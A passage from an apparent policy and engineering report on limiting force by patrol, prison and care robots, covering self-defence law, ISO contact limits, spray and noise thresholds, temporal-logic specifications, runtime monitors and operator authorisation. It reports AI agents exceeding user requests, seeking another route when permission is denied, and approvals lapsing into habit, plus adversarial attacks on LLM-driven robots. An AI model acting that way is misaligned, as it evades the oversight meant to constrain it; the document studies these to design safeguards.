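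People may also defend themselves against a robot. In *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) apply the two main requirements of American self-defence law to robots in public places. The person must reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent, and the response must be proportionate to the threat. The belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong, and it can depend on the person's history, such as past abuse. Fear of harm next week or anger about harm that has ended is not enough. Most states do not require people to retreat first.

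Because a robot is property, destroying one may be a proportionate response to a threat that would not justify seriously injuring a human. Zhu and colleagues also argue that courts should accept fear of a robot more readily than fear of a person, because few people know how robots behave.

They describe three hypothetical encounters in which a robot follows sensible navigation rules and still frightens someone:

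- A robot quietly follows a person walking home alone at night, keeping a constant distance, then speeds up to pass.
- At a bus stop, a robot keeps moving into the centre of a person's view so that they can see it, and blocks their view of the buses.
- A legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and suddenly sits down, which its designers meant as a safe response.

In each case, Zhu and colleagues think the person could be justified in using force against the robot. These scenarios show how a robot can provoke the "assault" it then detects, though no court has tested them and the details would matter. Slowing down is only a partial solution. In one experiment Zhu and colleagues cite, people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, possibly because they noticed it sooner. A robot coming up behind someone should make itself noticeable early, leave plenty of room and avoid speeding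 up close to the person.

Before labelling a kick as aggression, the operator should check the robot's speed, distance and direction over the previous several seconds. If the robot was closing in on the person, it should stop and move back. People understand stepping back as a signal, and American law has given it weight. In Rowe v. United States, a man who had kicked another regained his right to self-defence by stepping back before the other attacked him with a knife. A robot has no right to self-defence, but backing away could remove the person's reason to keep hitting it.

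Zhu and colleagues leave out care robots because they expect people near these robots to be trained or familiar with them. A nurse may be, but a patient with dementia who wakes to find a metal arm under her shoulder is not, and she has at least as much reason to be afraid as the person on the pavement.

### A rule for doubt

A robot will often have to act before anyone knows whether a person is resisting, or why. This uncertainty may lower the permitted force but never raise it. If a patient may be refusing, the robot treats her as refusing. If a prisoner may be attacking someone, that possibility alone does not permit the robot to use the spray. If he might have a weapon, the robot should look again and keep people clear, but it may not use more force for that reason.

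This rule would make care robots useless if they withdrew at every touch. Volunteers testing Jenamani and colleagues' feeding robot were least satisfied with a version that withdrew from the mouth at any touch. After a light or unclear contact, a care robot can stop pressing, yield to the person's movement and ask whether to continue. It should withdraw if the person pushes again or doesn't answer.

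The rule is hardest to defend when waiting endangers someone else. Suppose the prisoner in the yard ignores the order to step back, kneels and puts both hands on the other man's chest, and the detector reports an assault. The prisoner may be attacking the man or trying to restart the man's heart, and in the second case spraying the prisoner could stop the resuscitation.

Under the rule, the spray stays locked while the scene fits both explanations, but the officer immediately sends guards and medical staff, moves the robot to get a better view and asks, "Is he breathing?" If the prisoner starts punching the man's head, the officer no longer has serious doubt about the attack and can turn to the decision procedure for force. The officer needs a reasonable belief based on what is visible, not proof, because requiring certainty would leave almost every victim unprotected. The officer may still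 not know whether the attacker is confused or ill, and that doubt is a reason to use the least force that will protect the victim.

Any estimate of the odds of an attack would come largely from a detector whose alarms are often wrong, and more often wrong about some groups than others. This weakens the possible objection that, at even odds, a victim's life matters more than a rescuer's stinging eyes. Even so, in some real attacks the victim will suffer an injury during the few seconds of delay that earlier spray would have prevented. The harm increases with the distance to the nearest guard, so an agency that uses a robot to justify removing guards from the yard makes the rule's worst case more likely.

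## Physical limits on contact

The harm a robot does when it presses on a person depends on how hard it presses, over what area and for how long, whether an officer authorised the force or the robot bumped into the person by accident. Engineers have figures for these because some factories let robot arms work beside people without a fence. The figures help to prevent accidents, but people can easily mistake them for a measure of acceptable force.

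### Force and pressure limits from factories

Most of the numerical limits come from ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. It caps the force on each region of the body, and the cap depends on whether the person can get away. In "quasi-static" contact, the robot can trap a body part against something else, while in "transient" contact the person is free to recoil. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that transient contact lasts less than half a second and that the permitted force is at least double the limit for quasi-static contact.

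The limits for the chest are 280 newtons (N) for a brief impact and 140 N, roughly the weight of 14 kg, for sustained pressing. If a robot traps someone, the limit is 280 N for the first half-second and 140 N after that, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022).

A limit on force alone would allow a robot to press a dangerously sharp edge against someone. A push of 140 N produces a pressure of 280 N/cm² through half a square centimetre, but only 2.8 N/cm² through a 50 cm² pad. The standard therefore limits pressure too. According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and force limits for broad or padded surfaces. Zanella and colleagues suggest that a designer who knows the contact area can raise the force limit in proportion to it. That is reasonable for small areas, but a wide pad can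 still compress someone's ribs, so a robot should meet both limits.

The limits are based mainly on when pain begins. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find the pressure at which pain began. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), adds that some collision limits are based instead on the onset of minor injury, such as swelling or a small bruise.

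These numbers are provisional. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, warned that new force limits need new values for the stiffness of the body, because testing robots with the old stiffness values could endanger workers' health. Work on a successor to the 2016 document, covering biomechanical thresholds, began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from DIN, Germany's standards body. A separate draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), would set limits for foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, but it has gone back to its committee. Misuse is closer than normal use to what a patrol robot encounters, but the draft covers the body only up to the shoulders.

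### Which standards cover which robots

In 2025 ISO copied the contact limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. In the new edition, ISO also stopped treating any robot as "collaborative" in itself, so a company must now show that a particular use is safe. For example, a padded arm may be safe when it hands a patient a cup but dangerous when it reaches across her face.

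ISO 10218-2 doesn't apply to police or care robots, because it excludes law enforcement, health care, lifting people, and service robots that the public can approach (ISO, 2025). The manufacturer of a patrol robot may use the standard's contact limits, but meeting them does not show that the robot complies with a standard written for patrol robots.

ISO 13482 better suits a car-park patrol robot or a machine that lifts care-home residents. The current edition dates from 2014, and by June 2026 a final draft of its replacement was in ISO's approval phase. The draft covers personal and commercial service robots and the conditions for physical contact. It excludes medical uses, so a hospital robot may need to meet other rules.

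Standards give less guidance on walking robots. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stays upright without actively balancing. ISO had a committee draft for self-balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, in June 2026, but it covers only workplaces closed to the public and excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely. A prison yard is hard to classify because prisoners are neither staff nor ordinary members of the public. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025. Singapore's humanoids could therefore be working beside officers before the standard is finished.

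China is considering mandatory rules. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported on 2 December 2026 that the industry ministry was seeking comments on plans for nine humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety. Another, on ethics, would require the user to actively confirm intimate physical contact. The standards haven't been written yet, so drafters elsewhere can't copy any numbers from them. A confirmation rule would need to let the user withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

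The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets no limits on contact force. It requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts and to address the psychological stress of working with a machine. If the power or network fails, the machine must not drop anything it is holding, which matters when a robot is lifting a person. The regulation excludes weapons and machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". A robot built for police may therefore be exempt even if a similar model sold to a shopping centre is not.

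The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). A 2026 amendment moves the EU's requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the regulation, through a further act due by 2 August 2028.

### How fast a robot may hit someone

A limit on force becomes a limit on speed through a simple model of a collision. The robot and the body part are two masses, and the flesh between them is a spring. The robot hits a person who is standing still, the flesh compresses, and at the moment of greatest compression both masses are moving at the same speed. By then the spring has absorbed some of the robot's energy of motion:

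½μv² = F² ÷ 2k

Rearranging gives the permitted speed:

v = F ÷ √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot)

Here F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part and μ is the "reduced mass", which is always smaller than either of the two masses. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the standard's values. For the chest, these are a force limit of 140 N (doubled to 280 N for a brief impact), a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg.

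For a 510 kg wheeled robot such as PROTECT:

μ = 1 ÷ (1/40 + 1/510) ≈ 37.1 kg

v = 280 ÷ √(37.1 × 25,000) ≈ 0.29 m/s

For a 70 kg humanoid, about the weight of Unitree's H2, μ is about 25.5 kg and v is about 0.35 m/s. The wheeled robot is seven times heavier but must go only slightly slower, because the person's smaller mass largely determines μ. The standard itself uses only half the robot's moving mass, plus its load, which would raise the speeds to 0.30 m/s for the wheeled robot and 0.41 m/s for the humanoid. But that rule suits an arm bolted to the floor better than a machine whose whole body moves.

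A wheeled robot will often hit a shin before a chest, and the shin has a lower limit:

| Body part | Limit for a brief impact | Speed, 510 kg robot | Speed, 70 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 280 N | 1.32 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 0.29 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
| Thigh or knee | 440 N | 0.24 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| Lower leg | 260 N | 0.13 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| Face | 65 N, not doubled | 0.11 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

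The leg's effective mass is 75 kg, the mass of a whole body, because a standing person can't easily pull a leg back from an impact. A shin limit of 0.13 m/s is about a tenth of walking pace. A toddler's face may be level with an adult's thigh, and the standard has no values for children.

A patrol robot that always moved this slowly would not be useful. At 1 m/s, however, PROTECT would press on a chest with about 960 N in this model, more than three times the limit for brief contact, so it has to slow down or stop before it touches anyone. ISO/TS 15066 treats this as a separate method, called speed and separation monitoring. If the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 m/s², it travels 0.7 m in the 1.2 seconds before it stops. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.9 m in that time. The robot must therefore start reacting when the person is at least 2.6 m away,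 and further if the person might run.

A person with a wall behind them, such as a cornered prisoner, can't recoil and so absorbs nearly all the robot's energy. For this case, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the person's mass as infinite, which makes μ equal to the robot's mass. At the sustained chest limit of 140 N, the permitted speed is then 0.04 m/s for the 510 kg robot and 0.11 m/s for the humanoid. Even those speeds are safe only if the motors stop pushing on contact.

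All these speeds are starting points for tests. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) measured the impacts of two robot arms and found that the force could vary by more than 100% depending on where in its reach the arm struck. The model also leaves out falls. The top of a rigid 1.8 m pole falling from upright hits the floor at about 7 m/s, twenty times the humanoid's chest limit. A humanoid would bend and might slow its fall, but someone lying beside it would still be in danger.

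### Limits made for accidents

DGUV's stated aim was to keep the strain on workers low and tolerable when a collision happens despite precautions. Workers usually know the robot, are fit enough for the job and have no reason to resist. A care-home patient may have thin bones or an undetected cracked rib, or take drugs that make her bruise easily, so a threshold based on 100 healthy adults is a poor guide to when she would be hurt.

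Staying within a force limit also doesn't justify touching someone. A 50 N nudge to make the motionless prisoner step back is below every limit in the table, but it is still a use of force. A manufacturer that advertises "ISO-compliant force" has shown at most that its robot would probably not injure a healthy adult.

The limits can be too strict as well. Most of them mark the start of pain, so a robot could exceed one without injuring anybody, which might be justified if it were pulling someone out of the path of a car. Ordinary lifting also exceeds them. A 70 kg person weighs 687 N, so a robot with one arm under the person's back and the other under the thighs carries about 340 N on each arm. The sustained limits are 210 N for the back and 220 N for the thighs. Lifting robots need separate limits based on how well their pads spread the load.

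### Toppling someone with a gentle push

A force far below the chest limit can knock a person over. A standing body tips backwards when the turning effect of a push is greater than that of its weight, measured about the heels:

push × height of push = weight × distance from the heels to the point below the centre of mass

For a 70 kg adult, the weight is 687 N and the distance is about 0.10 m. If the push is at chest height, 1.3 m above the floor:

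push = 687 × 0.10 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 53 N

A steady push of about 50 N, the weight of a 5 kg bag, is enough to topple an adult who does not step or lean into it. That is little more than a third of the limit for sustained force on the chest. If the person is already leaning back, so that their centre of mass is only 0.05 m horizontally in front of their heels, about 26 N is enough.

The calculation shows when a person has to step back. Most people can do so, and only some will fall. Those most likely to fall include people with Parkinson's disease, people who are drunk, handcuffed prisoners and anyone with a bench behind their knees. A brief bump can have the same result. In the collision model, a 510 kg robot that touches a person's chest at the permitted 0.29 m/s leaves the person moving backwards at about 0.27 m/s, and the robot keeps pushing unless it brakes. The contact limits don't cover injuries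 from hitting the floor, such as a broken hip in an older person.

### Holding someone who struggles

The limits in the tables do not change with duration after the first half-second. They are the same for 140 N on the chest whether it lasts one second or ten minutes, although the person has to lift that load with every breath. Pressure on the trunk has contributed to deaths in restraint, as described earlier, so a force limit for holding a person would also need a time limit and a check on breathing.

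Pressure too low to hurt can still cause injury if it lasts long enough. If lifting pads spread a patient's weight of 687 N over 1,000 cm², the average pressure is about 0.7 N/cm², or 52 mmHg. This is above 32 mmHg, a commonly quoted threshold for closing the small blood vessels in the skin. A one-minute lift at 52 mmHg is harmless for most people, but a robot that leaves someone lying on its arms for hours could cause a pressure sore.

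A patient who struggles adds force that the robot did not command. The load on the patient's ribs can rise from 50 N to 200 N while a stiff arm stays still, so the arm has to give way as the load rises.

Keeping a robot's arm away from the head and neck is also harder when the person moves. According to DGUV guidance, preventing contact there normally requires safely monitored limits on the robot's position. Those limits work for a worker standing at a bench, but a patient who slides down the bed moves her neck into the space that was safe for her shoulder. The robot therefore has to track her, or stop when it can't.

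### Irritant spray

Official guidance on irritant spray mostly covers when and where it may be used, and sets few numerical limits. The UN human rights office's 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons limits hand-held irritants to situations with an imminent threat of injury, and warns against using them in closed spaces without adequate ventilation or a way out. In Tali v. Estonia (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found that guards had mistreated a disobedient prisoner on whom they used pepper spray, a baton and a restraint bed. The court cited the view of Europe's anti-torture committee that pepper spray should not be used in confined spaces.

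The average concentration of irritant in a closed room depends on how long the spray runs and the size of the room. A 20-second burst in a 15 m³ cell leaves 200 times as much irritant per cubic metre as a two-second burst in a 300 m³ hall. An officer who sprays inside a cell also breathes the irritant, which discourages long bursts. A remote operator doesn't breathe it, so the robot should measure the room and limit the length of the burst accordingly.

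Many American police policies call for short bursts of spray, about a second each, with a separate justification for each burst. The press account of PROTECT gives a figure of 20 seconds, which would be far longer if it means continuous spraying. A robot should also keep its distance. British police guidance has advised against spraying from less than a metre away unless it can't be avoided, because the jet's pressure can damage an eye. PROTECT's 5 m reach would allow it to spray from farther away than that, and a range sensor can measure a metre more accurately than an officer can in a fight.

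Asthma is the clearest medical danger when pepper spray is used. A 2003 report from the US National Institute of Justice reviewed 63 deaths in custody after police used pepper spray. It found that the spray had contributed to two of them, and both people had asthma. The review covered only deaths, so it can't be used to estimate the risk per use. A prison can check its medical records for asthma before it sends a robot with spray into a yard, but on a public street the operator won't know who has asthma or who is standing downwind.

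### Sound and light

Noise has better numbers, though these too come from workplaces. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommends no more than 85 decibels (dBA) over an eight-hour day, and halves the time for every 3 dB above that:

permitted time = 8 hours ÷ 2^((level − 85)/3)

The NIOSH limit allows a daily total of 15 minutes at 100 dBA, 28 seconds at 115 dBA or about 3 seconds at 125 dBA. In the open, sound from a small source falls by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. A device that produces 137 dB at 1 m would produce about 125 dB at 4 m, where a prisoner would reach the daily limit in about 3 seconds. A narrow beam or a corridor with hard walls can keep the level higher, so an agency needs to measure it at the person's ear. NIOSH accepts that some workers exposed to 85 dBA over a 40-year career will lose hearing. Its limit is a sensible ceiling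 for speech, but staying within it does not make a painful blast safe.

New York's police agreed in a 2021 settlement to stop using the deterrent tone on their long-range acoustic devices, but kept the devices for spoken announcements. The same rule would work for a robot, because a tone that hurts people contains no instruction they can follow.

Flashing light can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises keeping strobe lights to four flashes a second or fewer, which lowers the risk without removing it. Brightness is harder to limit because the same lamp dazzles more at night. Someone who can't see may fall on a step. Light can also stop people from obeying an order, since a dazzled person can't find the door they have been told to use. For the same reason, an operator should not use spray, sound and light together on someone who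 is expected to obey.

### Numbers a drafter could set

The values below assume that the operator has already met the conditions for any deliberate force.

| Subject | Possible limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a 510 kg wheeled robot within touching distance | 0.1 m/s | Calculated from the shin limit and rounded down; test on the robot |
| Speed of a 70 kg humanoid within touching distance | 0.15 m/s | Calculated in the same way; the risk from falls needs research |
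| Distance at which a robot moving at 1 m/s starts to react | 2.6 m | Calculated from assumed braking; measure on the robot |
| Accidental force on a healthy adult's chest | 280 N for 0.5 seconds, then 140 N | Sourced, for factory workers |
| Accidental force on a child or frail adult | No figure | Needs research |
| Steady contact with a standing person before the robot must back off | 25 N | Calculated; needs research with older people |
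| Holding someone who resists | No figure | Needs research on duration, breathing and struggling |
| Distance for spray | At least 1 m | Sourced, from British police guidance |
| Length of a spray burst | 1 second, then a new decision | Sourced, from American police policies; the safe dose needs research |
| Spray in a closed space | None without ventilation and a way out | Sourced, from UN guidance |
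| Loudness of speech at the ear | 85 dBA | Sourced, for workers |
| Painful tones | None | A policy choice, with New York's settlement as a precedent |
| Flashing light | 4 flashes a second | Sourced, from British safety advice; brightness needs research |

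## Writing the rules in a form a machine can check

Most limits proposed so far are written for people to read. Software can enforce "stop when the person stops resisting" only after somebody has decided which sensor reading counts as the end of resistance, how fast the robot must react and what it does next. These decisions turn a policy into a specification, a set of conditions that a program can check as true or false at any moment. The times below are illustrative unless a source is named.

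### Seven states

A specification can start from a list of states, meaning the things the robot may be doing, with the conditions for moving between them.

| State | What the robot does | What moves it to another state |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Watches or patrols | There is a request to make: speak. Possible attack, illness or weapon: call a human |
| Speak | Gives one request or warning | The message ends: wait |
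| Wait | Stays still and silent while a timer runs | The person complies: observe. Time runs out: speak once more, or call a human |
| Call a human | Alerts an operator and shows live video | The operator has something to say: speak. The operator authorises one use of force: act. The operator ends the encounter, or nobody answers in 20 seconds: withdraw, with the alarm still on |
| Act under authorisation | Carries out that one use of force | Resistance ends, the authorisation expires or the operator lets go of the button: release |
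| Release | Shuts off the spray, stops pushing, or lowers anyone it is holding and lets go | Nobody depends on the robot for support: withdraw |
| Withdraw | Moves back if that is safe, and stays there | The operator decides to start again: observe |

The robot can enter "act", the state in which it uses force, only from "call a human". No transition leads from "wait" to "act", so a prisoner who ignores five orders is no closer to being sprayed than one who ignores a single order. "Release" and "withdraw" together make up safe withdrawal, which the robot begins from any other state if an essential sensor or the link to the operator fails. A care robot needs one more state, "assist", for contact that the person accepts. If the person refuses, the robot moves straight from "assist" to "release".

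The rules need separate conditions for waiting and withdrawing, because doing nothing is often the right action. Ramnauth and colleagues put a robot in the homes of autistic adults to practise small talk with them. The robot skipped a planned session when its camera and microphone picked up several people in conversation, and the researchers concluded that the most important safety behaviour was often not to start.

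### Six rules in temporal logic

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, such as whether anyone gave a warning. Engineers write these rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "until" and "within two seconds" to ordinary logic. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses a version called signal temporal logic, which applies to measured quantities and exact times.

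The rules below use a few symbols. □ means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", and → means "if the left side is true, so is the right". ◆[a,b] means "at some moment between a and b seconds ago", and ■[0,b] means "throughout the last b seconds".

| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | No force without a live authorisation | □(force → live) |
| Expiry | An authorisation is live for at most 5 seconds after a human gives it | □(live → ◆[0,5] approve) |
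| Warning | No force unless a warning ended between 3 and 30 seconds ago | □(force → ◆[3,30] warned) |
| Stopping | No force once resistance has been absent for half a second | □(■[0,0.5] ¬resist → ¬force) |
| Damage | Force never exceeds the lower of two limits, one for resistance (r) and one for danger to people (d) | □(level ≤ min(r, d)) |
| Lost link | After half a second without a link, the robot is releasing or withdrawing | □(■[0,0.5] ¬link → safe) |

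Suppose a prisoner stops fighting at 10.0 seconds. At 10.3 seconds, the stopping rule does not yet apply because the last half-second includes resistance. The rule applies from 10.5 seconds, and the spray must then be off. If a faulty detector reported a moment of resistance every 0.4 seconds, the rule would never apply, because half a second would never pass without reported resistance. The one-second limit on each burst is therefore a useful backup.

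Neither r nor d takes damage to the robot as an input, so a dented panel can't raise the permitted level, as the damage rule requires. Damage could still affect the level indirectly if a kick knocked the camera sideways and the software mistook the moving image for a fight. Under the earlier rule for doubt, software may therefore lower d by itself, but only a human who marks an attack on a particular person may raise it.

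All six rules depend only on what has already happened, so a program can check them with a few timers and a short memory. Duties with a deadline are harder. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping* points out that a method that predicts only one step ahead can enforce standing prohibitions but not sequences or time windows. If a robot must be able to lower a patient within 20 seconds, it has to check before lifting her that it could lower her in that time from every point in the lift.

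A robot that does nothing would satisfy all six rules, so a full specification also needs duties, such as alerting an officer within two seconds of a suspected attack.

### Enforcing the rules on a learned model

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Training can make such a model likely to follow a rule, but nobody can inspect the network and confirm that it always will. Engineers therefore have to enforce the rules from outside the model, as they have long done for other robot controllers.

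Ramnauth and colleagues apply the method to language models. They point out that a filter that scores a sentence after the model has written it only detects violations, while preventing them means removing unsafe actions from the set the system can carry out. In their design, a base model proposes an action and a separate observer tests it before anything happens. If the action fails, the model must try again or the system uses a prepared safe response. Each rule has a tolerance, so a slightly cold reply may pass, but rules on force should have no tolerance.

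Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, tested a similar arrangement on a wheeled robot whose plans came from a language model. A second language model, which never saw the user's instructions, combined general safety rules with a map of the surroundings and wrote temporal-logic rules for that place. Another program then checked each plan against those rules. Under deliberate attempts to make the robot misbehave, this arrangement cut the share of unsafe plans it carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%. The mathematical guarantee covers only the rules as written, so it gives no protection if the second model misunderstands what the designer meant. People should write the rules on force and settle them in advance, and a language model should at most help to identify doors and rooms.

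*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that software agents followed their timed rules in 100% of benchmark cases. These agents' actions are logged as commands, so a program can check their order exactly. A robot has no comparable record of when a person stopped resisting. *RoboSafe* (2025) is closer to the robot's problem because it checks a robot agent's recent actions against timed rules, but it still depends on correctly recognising what has just happened.

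#### The runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is a small separate program that checks each command before it reaches the motors or devices. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built one for a care robot that guides diabetic patients through meals and exercise. With nine rules loaded, it produced the right instruction in all 750 test cases. It took 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, which would leave about 0.4 of the stopping rule's 0.5 seconds for sensing and closing a valve.

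The test fed the monitor simulated conditions, so it shows that the program applied its rules correctly but not that a robot would detect a patient's pain. The monitor ran on a separate computer connected by Wi-Fi, but a monitor for force has to run inside the robot so that it keeps working if the connection fails. It also needs its own evidence of resistance, because otherwise a learned model that misread a scene could pass its mistake on to the monitor meant to catch it.

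#### Control barrier functions

A monitor that can only allow or block a movement would make a robot jerk to a halt every few seconds. A control barrier function adjusts the movement instead. The designer defines a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, and requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. To keep a robot half a metre from a person, h is the distance minus 0.5 m. With γ at 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 2.5 m away, at 0.5 m/s from 1 m away, and not at all from 0.5 m. If the learned model commands 1 m/s at a distance of 1 m, the filter substitutes 0.5 m/s, the nearest permitted value.

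If the person walks towards the robot at 0.8 m/s from 1 m away, the robot has to back away at 0.3 m/s or more. The guarantee holds only while some command satisfies the constraint, and none does if a wall behind the robot stops it from backing away.

The same method can limit the energy of an impact. Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026), in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, count only the energy of motion towards the expected point of contact. With a limit of 0.05 joules, their robot arm reached 0.56 m/s, close to the 0.61 m/s it reached without a filter. Applying the same limit to the whole arm's energy held it to 0.14 m/s. The directional filter also doesn't restrict retreat, so a rule meant to prevent hitting people doesn't slow the robot when it lets go. But the filter only works if the expected point of contact can be identified.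 When that point is unclear, as it often is in a struggle, the slower whole-arm limit is the better choice.

Zanella and colleagues also ran the arm into a soft object. The filter cut the peak force from about 13.4 to 10.3 newtons, but the arm then kept pressing with about 9 newtons, with or without the filter. Limiting the force of an impact therefore does not limit how hard the robot presses afterward. *Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2025) describes a barrier on the contact force itself, which could use the factory limits in the previous section.

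These filters correct the commands and leave the model unchanged, so engineers can add them to a model they did not build, as *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes. Two problems matter when the robot is holding a person. Vision-language-action models usually plan a short run of movements at once. According to *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), correcting these movements one by one can make the robot jitter, so its method filters the whole run together. Learned filters can also be too cautious. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), one kept a robot from spilling a bag's contents but also kept it from lifting the bag. A filter that stopped a robot halfway through lowering a patient would leave her suspended.

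#### Hardware limits

Hardware should enforce any rule it can without judging the scene. A spring can close the spray valve when power fails, and a metering chamber can hold just enough liquid for one second. Motors can be too weak to exceed a chosen force. Such parts keep working even when all the software is wrong, but the position they take in a failure has to suit the task. A spray valve should close, but a lifting arm should not open, because it would drop the patient.

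### Designing the authorisation

The specification treats "approve" as a single event, but whether the operator has exercised judgement depends on what the screen shows and how heavy the workload is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a design that several makers of AI agents arrived at separately, in which the system pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. The paper identifies approval fatigue as a central weakness, because people who see many prompts start to accept them without reading them.

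In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated AI assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of those seven. People who could set standing rules in advance let through about 60%, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then said yes when asked. Spraying a man is much more serious than sending an email, and officers would have training, but the result is a reason not to count approvals as evidence of control. Software professionals interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise described clicking through familiar prompts under time pressure.

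More prompts can make matters worse. In the model from *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a reviewer with five requests reads each one, but a reviewer on the three-hundredth approves a harmful action out of habit. This result was calculated, not observed in people, but it fits Yan's. It is another reason for the software never to propose force. If its alarms are only a signal to look, the officer has no approve button to press by reflex, however many alarms are false.

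#### What the operator sees

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of coding agents that damaged people's files, found that approval prompts often showed a command without its effect. A robot's approval button marked "device 3" would have the same flaw. The screen should instead outline everyone the spray would reach. In the yard, the officer also needs facts the video doesn't show, including the time until a guard arrives, the warnings and bursts already given, any record of asthma, and how far the video lags behind events. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) raises this problem of missing facts for software agents.

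The screen should not recommend force. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 people classify ambiguous images as enemies or civilians in a simulated drone mission. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their classification in 58% of cases and their decision on whether to kill in 62%. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, close to chance.

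Those participants had recorded their own judgement before they heard the robot's. Hiding the software's label until the officer has recorded a view, as suggested earlier, is therefore not enough. The rules should also let the label lead the officer to cancel an authorisation, but never to change a "no" to a "yes". In a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, participants questioned a robot adviser's moral authority and none reported following it blindly. People may be more wary of a machine's moral advice than of its reports of what it detects, or they may not notice how much the advice influences them.

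#### What counts as a decision

To authorise force, the officer logs in by name, marks the attacker and the person in danger, chooses one action, and holds down a button for as long as the action lasts. The button should not work until the officer has had live video for at least three seconds. The officer has no deadline to approve, and not responding always counts as refusal. Each authorisation covers one burst of force. A timer running out, a supervisor's general order or an approval from five minutes ago does not count as authorisation.

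When a robot is refused permission to use a device, the refusal has to cover other ways of achieving the same aim. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that AI agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. A robot that was refused the spray could do the same by driving at the prisoner, so the specification must count an advance meant to move someone as force.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists remedies for fatigue in human supervisors, including rotating staff between tasks, auditing, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. The officer who wants the yard cleared before lunch should not also authorise the spray. Audits matter more in a small prison that may have only one officer on duty.

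### Words no sensor can measure

Some of the most important words in force policy are not defined by any measurement. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) explains that a constraint can guarantee that a system never enters a given state, but the proportionality of harm is fundamentally hard to express as a constraint. Asaro's objection to autonomous force implies that "reasonable" is no easier to express.

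*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) considers a milder case, a care robot that must open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. If the user is highly distressed, the robot must open them even then. Fuzzy logic can give "highly distressed" a degree of truth between 0 and 1, which helps the robot compare cases, but somebody still has to judge what degree is high enough for the robot to open the curtains.

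One solution is a stricter condition that sensors can check. The specification might unlock the spray only if the attacker is within 2 m of the person in danger. An inspector can test this with a tape measure, and the condition rules out spraying a man who is only kicking the robot. But it also keeps the spray locked while a prisoner throws stones at someone from 10 m away, and prisoners may learn the 2 m limit.

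The alternative is to let a human decide. A person can recognise that the stone-thrower is dangerous and that two friends wrestling are harmless, but people are slower and less consistent, and nobody can test an officer's judgement against every case in advance.

Requiring both the sensors and an officer to approve the spray reduces wrongful uses but also blocks some warranted ones. If sensors unlock the spray in 90% of the attacks that warrant it, and officers authorise it in 90% of those, it is available in 81%. If sensors wrongly unlock it in 5% of harmless scuffles, and officers wrongly approve it in 20% of those, it is misused in 1%. These figures are invented and assume that sensors and officers err independently. If officers tend to approve the spray because the sensors have unlocked it, misuse would be higher than 1%. For a weapon, accepting more misses in exchange for fewer wrongful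 uses is sensible if a guard is near.

Even measurable rules can fail to serve their purpose. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that a formally valid plan may not match what the user intended when its assumptions about the surroundings are wrong. The 2 m rule assumes that the sensors can see everyone, and that assumption would fail if a man were lying behind a bench.

### When two rules conflict

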